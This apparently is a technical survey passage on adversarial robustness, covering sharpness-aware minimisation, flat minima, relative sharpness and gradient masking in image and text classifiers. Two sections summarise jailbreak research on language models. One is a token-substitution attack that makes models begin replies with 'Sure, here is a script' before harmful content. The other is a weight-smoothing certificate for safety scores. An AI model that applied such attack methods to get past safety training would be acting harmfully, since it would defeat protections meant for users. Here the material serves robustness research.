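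A Rashomon set doesn't always contain a robust model. Hsu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, short rule lists, which classify by a sequence of if-then rules, are fragile to small changes in binary inputs. They therefore propose switching to another model in the set after an attack. In their experiments with small decision trees, adversarial examples computed on the best tree were less effective against trees whose predictions differed more from that tree's.

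Their analysis of linear models explains why. An l2 attack of length ε on a model with weights v lowers the margin of another model with weights w by

ε · ‖w‖ · cos(angle between w and v)

If both weight vectors have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, an attack of length 0.5 lowers the attacked model's margin by 0.5 and the other model's by only 0.25. But if the attacker computes a new perturbation on the second model, the angle is zero and that model's margin falls by 0.5 too. Hsu and colleagues tested attacks on several trees at once and found that switching could still help, partly because a single perturbation that fools many different trees may not exist. They don't claim that diversity protects against every adaptive attack.

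## Does training for flat minima alone make a classifier robust?

Flatness concerns changes to the weights, but attackers change the input. The two are linked because the first layer multiplies the weights by the input, so a change to the weights can have the same effect on the product as a change to the input.

### Turning an input change into a weight change

Suppose a neuron computes the score w · x and an attacker adds δ to x. We want a weight change v that has the same effect on the unaltered input:

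w · (x + δ) = (w + v) · x

Expanding both sides leaves v · x = w · δ. Many choices of v satisfy this, and the shortest one points along x:

v = (w · δ) x / ‖x‖²

For a neuron with weights w, changing the image x by δ has the same effect as a weight change of length at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖. The weights therefore change by no larger a proportion than the image does. For example, if every value in a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5, shifting each value by 8/255 changes the image by 6.3% of its length, so a weight change of at most 6.3% has the same effect. For a whole layer with weight matrix W, the matching weight change is V = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖². If this is the first layer, the rest of the network receives the same input as it would under attack, so the final output is the same too.

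The match holds for only one image at a time. Let w = (2, 1), x = (1, 2) and δ = (0.5, 0). The perturbation δ raises the score w · x from 4 to 5, and so does the weight change v = (0.2, 0.4). On a second input, (2, −1), δ still raises the score by 1, but v has no effect. An attacker can choose a new δ for every image, while flatness usually describes how one shared weight change affects the average loss. That average can barely change even when the loss on one image rises sharply. If a weight change raises the loss by 5 on only one of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the average rises by 0.0001.

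Nonlinear layers break the equivalence deeper in the network. A later layer receives features φ(x), and the attack changes them by φ(x + δ) − φ(x), which isn't proportional to δ. If earlier layers amplify the perturbation, the matching weight change may fall far outside the flat region. Many weight changes also match no possible image. For example, reversing the sign of a weight has the same effect as reversing the sign of its input, but an input that comes from a ReLU unit is never negative.

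Even in the first layer of a convolutional network, changing the weights cannot always reproduce the effect of changing the image, because the same weights apply to every part of the image. Suppose a single weight w = 1 multiplies both pixels of the image (1, 1). Adding 0.1 to one pixel and subtracting 0.1 from the other changes the outputs to (1.1, 0.9). No change to w can produce these outputs, because it changes both by the same amount.

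*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) treats weight changes as a separate problem, which arises when an attacker flips bits in a computer's memory. The paper bounds how much the margin between two classes can change when each first-layer weight changes by up to ε. This bound grows with the size of the image and the weights of the later layers. It doesn't depend on the first layer's weights, though they largely determine how strongly the network reacts to a change in the image.

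Random weight changes are an especially weak test. The networks in the experiments below have about 11 million weights, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. Even if every small input change had a matching weight change, the matching weight changes would span at most 3,072 dimensions. On average, only about 0.03% of a random weight change's squared length would lie in those dimensions.

### From flat minima to small input gradients

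Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the first layer's product of weights and inputs to link flatness to input gradients. Let W₁ be the first layer's weight matrix, f the network's single output, and r the gradient of f with respect to W₁x. The chain rule gives

∇f with respect to W₁ = r xᵀ  and  ∇f with respect to x = W₁ᵀ r

The weight gradient has length ‖r‖ · ‖x‖. The input gradient has length at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖r‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. The input gradient is therefore at most ‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖ times as long as the weight gradient.

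The link to flatness needs a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared loss. The trace of the Hessian is then the average squared length of the gradient of f with respect to all the weights, so

average of ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) × trace of the Hessian

A small trace thus limits how fast the output changes around the training images, unless the first layer's weights are large. The rescaling example f(x) = a · max(0, bx) shows how much this exception matters. The squared input gradient at x = 1 is 1 wherever ab = 1, and the bound is b²(a² + b²):

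| | Trace | Bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 100.01 | 1.0001 | 1 |
| a = 0.1, b = 10 | 100.01 | 10,001 | 1 |

The bound is tightest at one of the two sharp settings and nearly useless at the other. Ma and Ying acknowledge the problem but argue that ordinary training keeps the layers balanced. When they trained a fully connected network on pictures of clothing, the first layer's norm rose from 1.03 to 2.27 and then levelled off.

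They also apply the result to convolutional networks, but the proof treats every entry of W₁ as a separate weight. If the second layer in the two-pixel example subtracts one output from the other, the squared input gradient is 2, which exceeds the bound of 1. The link may still hold approximately in practice. Ma and Ying trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many learning rates and batch sizes, and the solutions with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients. The experiments did not measure accuracy under attack.

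A small gradient at an image doesn't prevent the output from changing quickly a short distance away. Ma and Ying therefore prove a second bound for nearby points, assuming that training is stable at the minimum and that the weight gradient grows by no more than a fixed factor close to it. This bound is far too loose for the usual perturbation budgets. With generous values for its unknown constants, a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, it allows the output for a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 580 within an l2 budget of 0.5, when a change of about 1 is normally enough to flip a label. Walter and colleagues later derived a bound from relative sharpness, but it also covers only a small neighbourhood.

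### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020 as a way to train for flatness directly. It aims to lower the loss at the worst weight setting within a distance ρ:

minimise over w: max L(w + v), with the maximum taken over all ‖v‖ ≤ ρ

Each training step approximates the maximum with a single gradient:

1. Draw a batch of images and compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
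2. Move uphill to the perturbed weights w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the same batch at the perturbed weights.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step downhill, using the gradient from step 3.

SAM leaves the images unaltered during training. Each step needs two gradients instead of one, so training takes about twice as much compute. To first order, the loss at the perturbed weights is L(w) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM favours weights where the gradient g is small.

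*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) reports that SAM improves accuracy most when it computes a separate weight change for each image, and that sharing one change across a batch brings no gain over ordinary training unless the batch is small. The per-image version is also closer to an adversarial attack, since it uses the worst case for each image.

Even then, SAM and an attacker generally push the network in different directions. Let r now be the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output W₁x. For a single image, SAM's change to W₁ is proportional to r xᵀ, which moves that output along r. An attacker with a small l2 budget changes the image along W₁ᵀr, which moves the output along W₁W₁ᵀr. The two directions agree if the rows of W₁ are orthogonal and equally long. Otherwise, the attacker benefits from directions that the first layer amplifies, while SAM's change to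 W₁ does not account for that amplification. SAM also changes the weights in every layer, whereas the attacker can change only the image.

### The duality argument

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) proposed in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM and adversarial training are two forms of the same idea. All three later co-wrote *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) with a larger team. It presents more experiments and a revised theory, but because the papers share these three authors, they are not independent evidence.

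At a linear layer inside the network, adversarial training changes the input by δ, so the output Wx becomes Wx + Wδ. SAM changes the weights by V, so the output becomes Wx + Vx. The argument is that if the later layers tolerate small changes around Wx, they should tolerate them from either source. This is a reason to expect some benefit from SAM, but it doesn't show that SAM's changes include the ones an attacker would choose.

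The formal part applies a linear classifier to the example of Tsipras and colleagues, with p for the accuracy of the strong input, n for the number of weak inputs and η for their shift towards the label. Zhang and colleagues measure the classifier's reliance on the strong input by

R = (weight of the strong input) / (sum of the weights of the weak inputs)

They prove that a larger R gives higher robust accuracy, up to the value that adversarial training reaches, for budgets ε below η. They then compare three ways of training:

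- **Standard training:** R = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nη)
- **Adversarial training:** the standard value times η / (η − ε)
- **SAM:** the standard value times about 1 + 2ρ²/3, for small ρ

With p = 0.95 and η = 0.06, as in the earlier example, adversarial training at a budget of 0.03 doubles R. According to the third formula, SAM with ρ = 1 would raise R by two thirds.

That last figure comes from an error in the proof, which uses a factor of exp(−w²) where the model gives exp(−w²/2n). With the correct factor, SAM still shifts weight towards the strong input, but it multiplies R by only about 1 + ρ²/(3n), an increase of 0.013% for 2,500 weak inputs and ρ = 1. The proof also perturbs only the strong input's weight, whereas SAM perturbs all of them. Zhang and colleagues accept that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to networks with several layers, so the case for SAM rests mainly on experiments.

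### How much robustness SAM adds

Wei and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked it with 10-step PGD. These are their CIFAR-10 results under l-infinity attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
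| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% |

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) made the network more robust without lowering its clean accuracy, but the gain shrank from 16.5 percentage points at a perturbation size of 1/255 to 6.7 points at 2/255. On CIFAR-100, it shrank from 14.7 points to 4.8.

Neither paper tested SAM at the standard budget of 8/255. Any attack allowed within 2/255 is also allowed within 8/255, so the best SAM network's accuracy at 8/255 is at most 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.5% on CIFAR-100. It is probably close to zero, judging by how fast accuracy falls between the two smaller budgets. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44% at 8/255.

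Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack too, with an l2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual one:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Standard, SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

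On CIFAR-10, SAM's gain over SGD, a common method for updating weights, was 17 points under PGD and 20 under AutoAttack, so a weak PGD attack doesn't explain the gain. Larger classifier scores don't explain it either, because part of AutoAttack uses a loss that ignores their scale. At this small perturbation budget, SAM networks do seem harder to fool than SGD networks.

However, the size of SAM's gain depends heavily on the baseline. The paper's opening example compares SAM with Adam on CIFAR-100, where robustness rises 22 points, from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. Compared with SGD, the gain is 14 points. On CIFAR-10, switching from Adam to SGD added almost as much robustness as switching from SGD to SAM.

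The gain also varied with the architecture. With ρ apparently set to 0.1, SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.7% to 43.6% for PreActResNet-18, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider network and from 21.3% to 24.2% for a vision transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised it from 2.5% to 10.3%. Some figures need checking, because the AutoAttack accuracy for ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 is 47.8% in one of the paper's tables and 57.8% in another.

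ASAM, the version of SAM that measures weight changes relative to the size of each weight, reached at most 44.2% on the same test, while plain SAM reached 58.4% at ρ = 0.5. A given ρ means something different in the two methods, and ASAM normally uses larger values, so this gap doesn't show that allowing for rescaling is harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also tried other kinds of attack and other tasks:

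- **Distorted images:** An attack that bends the picture slightly left 54.9% accuracy with SAM, 35.2% with SGD and about 80% with adversarial training. When an attack rearranged pixels, SAM left 14.3% and SGD 10.0%.
- **Labelling every pixel:** On a standard set of photographs, the score under a 1/255 attack rose from 37.7 with SGD to at most 40.4 with SAM. An adversarially trained network scored 50.2.
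- **Film reviews:** One word-substitution attack on a small language model succeeded 17.1% of the time with SAM and 22.7% without it. A stronger attack succeeded 74.5% and 84.1% of the time.

SAM didn't help with ordinary image damage such as noise, blur and fog. Average accuracy was 32.6% with SAM at ρ = 0.3 and 34.9% with SGD.

Both papers recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. SAM trains faster, but adversarial training with a very small perturbation budget loses little accuracy. On CIFAR-100, training with an l2 budget of 16/255 gave 74.3% clean accuracy, about 2 points less than SGD, and 57.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than twice SAM's. SAM is therefore the better choice only for someone who can't accept even a small loss of clean accuracy or a much longer training run. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) combines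 the two approaches by perturbing both weights and images.

Training for flat minima can also help attackers. *Going Further* (2023) reports that networks trained with SAM make better surrogates for transfer attacks, especially when SAM's radius ρ is unusually large. On ImageNet, SAM with this large radius also had lower clean accuracy than SGD (67.89% versus 69.84%).

### Basin size in language models

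Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to large language models in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. They took three models with about 8 billion weights each and moved the weights in random directions. Performance stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed, so they describe the surrounding region as a basin. But even the smallest step they tried along the worst direction they could find destroyed all the abilities they tested, which shows that a model can be in a wide basin in random directions and still be extremely fragile in a chosen one.

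To get a guarantee from the random directions, they transfer randomised smoothing from inputs to weights. The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, and its score on a test, between 0 and 1, is the average over that noise. If someone then moves the weights by a distance D,

new score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(old score) − D/σ)

This is the same calculation that Cohen and colleagues use for images, and it covers every direction, including the worst.

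The embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), links changes in the weights to changes in the input. Replacing every occurrence of one token with another has exactly the same effect as overwriting the first token's vector with the second's. If a token appears twice in a prompt and the attacker replaces only one occurrence, no change to the stored vectors has the same effect. When the attacker replaces several tokens, D is the square root of the summed squared distances between the old and new vectors.

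The guarantee also assumes that the model runs with noisy weights, and it applies to the score averaged over the noise. For a single draw of the noise, the bound is weaker by an additional amount proportional to σ and to L, the fastest rate at which the score can change with the weights. L is hard to bound for a real model, and no finite L exists if the score jumps when a refusal turns into an answer.

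The guaranteed distances are tiny. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 with noise of σ = 0.003. Under the formula, the score is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 only while D is below 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. Many of the replacements they could certify were nearly meaningless, such as swapping rarely used special tokens or using the version of a word with a space in front. Most other replacements move the vectors too far, so the result offers little protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce content it should refuse.

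Training with noisy weights can widen the basin, and Chen and colleagues report a fivefold increase. If the score stayed at 0.9, the guaranteed distance would grow to about 0.019. They tried noisy training only while fine-tuning a model with half a billion weights. Under strong noise, the fine-tuned model could still hold a basic conversation, which the original could not, but it performed no better than a model that had not been pre-trained.

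They also argue the converse, that fragility to the worst weight change implies fragility to some input change. This is doubtful for language models, because the matching input may be a blend of many tokens, but an attacker typing a prompt can only choose whole tokens. The worst weight change may also alter layers that the attacker can't control so precisely.

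## Why does flatness protect only a small neighbourhood?

Walter and colleagues tried to use the link between input changes and weight changes to prove a guarantee for a whole network. They measured flatness only in the last layer, where the Hessian has a simple formula, and assumed a limit on how fast the output of the earlier layers can change with the input. The resulting guarantee covers a small region around each image. The proof has serious gaps, but the formula and the experiments help explain why a flat loss around an image is such weak evidence about what lies further away.

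### Relative sharpness in the last layer

Let φ be the vector of features that enters the last layer, and W that layer's weight matrix, with one row for each class. The class scores are Wφ, and their softmax probabilities are p₁, …, pₖ. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to row j is

(pⱼ − yⱼ) φ

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Differentiating again removes yⱼ, because the label doesn't depend on the weights. The block of the Hessian that belongs to row j is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) φφᵀ, and the trace of φφᵀ is ‖φ‖². Adding the traces for all classes and multiplying by the squared weight norm gives the relative sharpness for one image:

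κ = ‖W‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × ‖φ‖²

The middle factor depends only on the network's confidence. With ten classes, it is 0.9 when all are equally likely, 0.5 when two classes have 50% each, and about 0.02 when one class has 99%. The formula no longer contains the correct label, so a confident mistake gives the same value as an equally confident correct answer with features of the same length.

This is a simplified version of the measure that Petzka and colleagues proposed. It can change even when the network's probabilities don't, because adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the scores equally but can make ‖W‖² arbitrarily large. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) recommends subtracting the average row before measuring. Without this correction, the common convention of setting one class's row to zero doubles the measure on average. The error was much smaller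 in five ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, where the uncorrected value started 10% to 12% too high and moved towards the corrected one during training.

### From an input change to a bound on the loss

The argument has three steps:

1. **From input to features.** Suppose the features never change by more than L times the change in the image, and that φ has length at least r. An image change of length ε then changes φ by a fraction Δ of its length, where Δ is at most Lε/r.
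2. **From features to weights.** The new features equal φ + ΔAφ, where A is a rotation that turns φ towards the direction of the change. By Petzka and colleagues' identity, this has the same effect on the scores as changing the weights from W to W + ΔWA.
3. **From weights to loss.** A Taylor expansion around W limits how much such a weight change can raise the loss:

rise in loss ≤ Δ × ‖W‖ × ‖gradient with respect to W‖ + ½Δ²κ + remainder

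Walter and colleagues then assume that the network is at a minimum, drop the gradient term and bound the remainder. With k classes and m features, they get

rise in loss ≤ (L²ε² / 2r²) × κ + kmL⁶ε³ / 24r³

The bound applies to cross-entropy and to images scaled to a length of at most 1.

Lowering κ shrinks only the first part. When κ reaches zero, the second part still grows with ε, and it reaches the tolerated rise τ at

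ε = (r / L²) × (24τ / km)^(1/3)

The guaranteed radius therefore levels off at this value, however flat the loss becomes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, k is 10 and m is 512. If r = 1, L = 10 and τ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.0008, in units where the longest possible image has length 1. The usual l2 budget is about 0.009 in those units, nearly 12 times as large. Doubling L would cut the limit to a quarter.

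Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also points out that computing L exactly is NP-hard.

### Gaps in the proof

Opazo showed that the bound is false as stated, because a minimum of the average loss need not be a minimum for each image. Suppose the input x = 1 appears three times in the training data, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. The three gradients average to zero, but none of them is zero. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the bound allows. The bound also guarantees that the loss rises by at most 0.0001 within a radius of 0.030, but this step of 0.01 already exceeds that limit.

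The gradient term that the proof drops also matters in trained networks. Using five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images, Opazo moved the last layer's input features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case. At 0.1%, the gradient term was typically about 11 times as large as the curvature term.

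Restoring the gradient term does not fully repair the bound, because the remainder ignores the size of the weights. Suppose the features are the two input values and the rows of W are (100, 0) and (−100, 0). The input (0.1, 0.99) belongs to the first class, which scores 20 higher than the second. The network is almost perfectly confident, so both κ and the gradient are close to zero. Moving the input by 0.2 to (−0.1, 0.99) reverses the gap and raises the loss by about 20, but the bound allows a rise of only 0.0014, even with the gradient term. The limiting radius in the formula above is therefore not a reliable guarantee either.

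Opazo's replacement avoids both problems. Let d be the length of the change in features, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between any two rows of W. Then

rise in loss ≤ d‖g‖ + D²d² / 8

This bound holds for changes of any size, but it no longer includes relative sharpness. In the example with two input values, D is 200, and the bound guarantees that the loss rises by at most 0.1 within a radius of about 0.0045. Making the weights ten times larger would make this radius ten times smaller, although the loss would be even flatter at the original input.

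The bound covers changes to the image only if we have a value for L. With that value, we can already certify the label from the score gap, as designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks do. In the example, L is 1, so dividing the gap of 20 by the distance of 200 between the rows gives a radius of 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. This calculation doesn't use flatness, and rescaling the weights doesn't change the result.

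### Confidence changes flatness but not the boundary

Take a classifier with two classes and no bias term that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The gap between the two scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. Multiplying W by 5 raises the gap to 11 and the probability to 99.998%. The three factors of relative sharpness change as follows:

- **Squared weight norm:** 25 times as large.
- **Sum of p(1 − p):** from 0.18 to 0.000034, about 5,300 times as small.
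- **Squared feature norm:** unchanged.

Relative sharpness therefore falls about 213-fold. But multiplying both scores by 5 doesn't move the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs whose two scores are equal. The classifier gives every input the same label as before, so all its adversarial examples remain.

Raising the scores flattens the loss at some inputs but sharpens it at others. The same change makes relative sharpness about 11 times as high for an input with a confidence of 0.6, and 25 times as high at the decision boundary, where both classes always have a probability of one half.

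The table follows an attack that starts at a confidence of 0.9, crosses the boundary and ends at a wrong answer with the same confidence. It assumes the features keep the same length and gives sharpness in units where ‖W‖²‖φ‖² is 1 before the scaling.

| Original score gap | Loss | Loss after scaling by 5 | Sharpness | Sharpness after scaling by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (clean image) | 0.105 | 0.00002 | 0.18 | 0.0008 |
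| 1 | 0.31 | 0.007 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0 (boundary) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 5.0 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| −2.2 (wrong label) | 2.30 | 11.0 | 0.18 | 0.0008 |

Whether scaling makes this classifier more robust depends on how robustness is defined. Suppose the attack lowers the gap at a steady rate. If the loss may rise by only 0.1, scaling increases the safe distance from 33% to 80% of the distance to the boundary, but if the loss may rise by 2, scaling reduces it from 190% to 117%. Under the label-flip definition, the safe distance is 100% both before and after scaling. A flatter loss can therefore increase the safe distance for one limit on the loss and reduce it for another, while leaving robust accuracy unchanged.

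Walter and colleagues argue that the problem extends to most measures based on the Hessian. As the scores of a correctly classified image grow, the Hessian shrinks exponentially while the weight norm grows only in proportion to them, so multiplying the Hessian by any power of the weight norm can't compensate. The condition in their formal statement is too loose, since even a constant measure would meet it, but the argument works for any measure bounded by a power of the weight norm times a power of the Hessian's norm. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) and *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) also mention this dependence on confidence.

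### Basins with abrupt edges

Walter and colleagues used this scaling because it changes a network's sharpness without retraining. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They recorded the loss along the paths of a weak l2 attack with 25 steps of 0.001. The total budget of 0.025 was a twentieth of the usual l2 budget, and the unscaled ResNet-18 kept 90.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

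With larger factors, the loss rose less on most images, and for the largest factors the typical rise was close to zero. On one example image, the loss rose steadily from the first step with a factor of 0.5. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant over much of the path and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the flat stretch a basin and compare its edge to a slingshot.

The two-class table shows why the loss has this shape. Scaling up the scores pushes the loss towards zero before the boundary and multiplies it after the boundary. With a very large factor, the loss stays nearly flat up to the boundary and then rises steeply. The flat basin gets wider as the factor grows, but it can't extend past the nearest point where the label changes.

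The basin was also wider for images where the unscaled network had low relative sharpness, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. This result is more informative than the scaling experiment because it compares images within one unchanged network. Images with a large score gap are often both flatter and further from the boundary. Flatness may therefore help identify the most fragile images in a given network, even though artificially increasing it doesn't protect them. The score gap contains much of the same information and is easier to compute.

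Walter and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Under an l2 attack with a budget of 0.5, its basins were about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's. The trace of its Hessian was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. The much more robust network was slightly sharper by this measure, probably because adversarial training had made it less confident.

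### Adversarial examples in flat regions

A stronger attack continues past the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues ran 10 steps of PGD with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and measured relative sharpness after each step. Sharpness rose at first, peaked near the boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. The attack had reached what they call an "uncanny valley", a region where the network is extremely confident in the wrong answer.

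All four architectures showed this pattern on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the unattacked images already lay in fairly sharp regions, which fits the networks' lower confidence on that harder task. Sharpness still fell almost to zero by the end of the attack. Sharpness estimates for four earlier layers of one CIFAR-10 network also rose and fell.

The pattern in earlier layers has a mathematical reason. ReLU units and linear layers add no curvature, so all the curvature in such a network comes from the loss and passes backwards through the weights. If it is zero at the last layer, it is zero everywhere. Earlier layers can still be sharper than the last one. Plots by Walter and colleagues show much higher relative sharpness in some earlier layers, although they suggest that the last layer is always the sharpest. The mathematical argument does not hold for transformers, because their attention layers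 add curvature.

In the 2024 study, Walter and colleagues tested whether adversarial training removes the flat regions. They trained networks with l-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with a budget of 12/255. Networks with larger training budgets reached their peak sharpness later in the attack, and those trained above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions throughout. When the attack budget rose to 24/255, the flat regions reappeared. Adversarial training had moved them further from the images but had not eliminated them. This still helps, because an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 may not be able to reach them.

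#### Language models

In the same study, Walter and colleagues examined three language models with about 7 billion weights each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. The attack changed tokens in a prompt to make the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a script", followed by the harmful content requested in the prompt. They ran the attack for 100 rounds on 100 prompts and measured the average relative sharpness per token.

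For Vicuna, sharpness rose and then slowly fell. The pattern was weaker for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. For each model, sharpness clearly rose and fell on some individual prompts. Walter and colleagues concluded that language models also have uncanny valleys, and expected stronger attacks to reveal them more clearly. The averages give this conclusion only limited support. In the later paper's plots, sharpness stayed in the thousands for all three models, whereas it fell almost to zero for image classifiers.

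The difference may be partly due to the task. An image attack can keep raising the loss long after the label has changed. The language attack is meant to make one particular reply likely and can use only a fixed set of tokens, so it may succeed long before the model becomes highly confident in every word of that reply.

#### Detecting attacks

If adversarial examples lie in unusually flat regions, low sharpness could help detect them. Walter and colleagues distinguished clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy using a single threshold on relative sharpness. They present this as a preliminary result and did not test an attacker who knows about the threshold. Such an attacker could stop soon after the label changes, or aim for the same confidence as on a clean image. By the closed formula, relative sharpness with W fixed depends only on the class probabilities and the length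 of the features, so an attacker could match a clean image's sharpness by matching those two quantities.

### When high confidence blocks an attack

Scaling can also make a standard attack fail. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights in a ResNet-18 by up to 100 and reran the 10-step PGD attack at 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 93% at a factor of 100, matching the clean accuracy. But the scaled networks still misclassified every adversarial example computed on the original network, so the scaling had caused gradient masking without adding robustness.

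They describe the result as evidence that flatness in the last layer carries over to the input, and argue that PGD can't succeed without curvature. But PGD only needs a slope, and on a perfectly linear loss a single gradient step would be enough. The attack fails because large scores make the gradient vanish, as in the CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein broke by rescaling its scores.

AutoAttack's scale-invariant loss avoids this problem. For a correctly classified image, its untargeted form is

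−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

A factor of 100 cancels out, and so does a constant added to every score.

Attacks on text classifiers can fail in the same way, even if they don't use gradients. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) divided a film-review classifier's scores by a small number, the temperature, which made it more confident without changing any label. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%. The attack chooses words by how much they change the predicted probability, but that probability was now almost always close to 100%.

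Raina and colleagues found that one adversarial training method unintentionally made the classifier just as overconfident, because it normalised the gradients during training. Accuracy under the same attack was 61.1%, but most of the apparent gains disappeared when the attacker adjusted the temperature before searching for adversarial examples.

A high temperature during training has a less certain effect. Raina and colleagues report that it made their classifiers genuinely more robust to attacks not used in training. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports large gains for image classifiers against untargeted gradient-based attacks. But training with a high temperature tends to make a network produce larger scores. If the temperature is then removed, those scores can mask the network's gradients, so the gains need checking with attacks that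 don't depend on the scale of the scores.

### Do geometric measures predict robust accuracy?

Some evidence does link sharpness to vulnerability. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with versions made by two more efficient training methods, one of which starts from a pre-trained model. The efficiently trained versions were less secure, and they were also sharper in weight space in every comparison. This is only a correlation, because the training methods could have affected security and sharpness separately. Differences in the models' confidence could also explain part of the difference in sharpness.

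Curvature with respect to the image is closer to what an attacker exploits than curvature with respect to the weights. In You and Lee's experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was generally smaller in networks trained with their loss, which were also more robust. But scaling up the scores of a correctly classified image also lowers this curvature. Input curvature therefore helps describe how adversarial training changes a network, but measuring it can't replace an attack as a test of robustness.

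Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel in the Hessian's trace when a network is not at a minimum. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) avoids this by squaring its diagonal entries before averaging them. Squaring does not remove the effect of confidence, because the last layer's diagonal entries all contain the factor p(1 − p).

Other studies measured geometry along the path of an attack. Durgule reported similar loss curves for two networks trained with l-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At a test budget of 0.2, the first had a robust accuracy of 8.4% and the second 68.2%. Yet after 20 steps of PGD, their average losses were only 0.39 and 0.44, and the more robust network had the higher loss.

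This contrast is weaker than it looks because Durgule recorded the losses at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar losses. The experiment does show that geometry measured at one budget can fail to predict robustness at a larger one. The stability of the gradient's direction also predicted robustness poorly. The average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2.

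In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured how far an attack moves an image's features. They trained 48 small networks on MNIST, 45 of them adversarially with one of three single-step attacks. When each network was tested against the attack used to train it, the networks trained on the attack they call l-infinity lost the least accuracy. But the features in those networks moved the furthest on average across all three attacks, so ranking the defences by accuracy appeared to give the opposite order from ranking them by feature movement.

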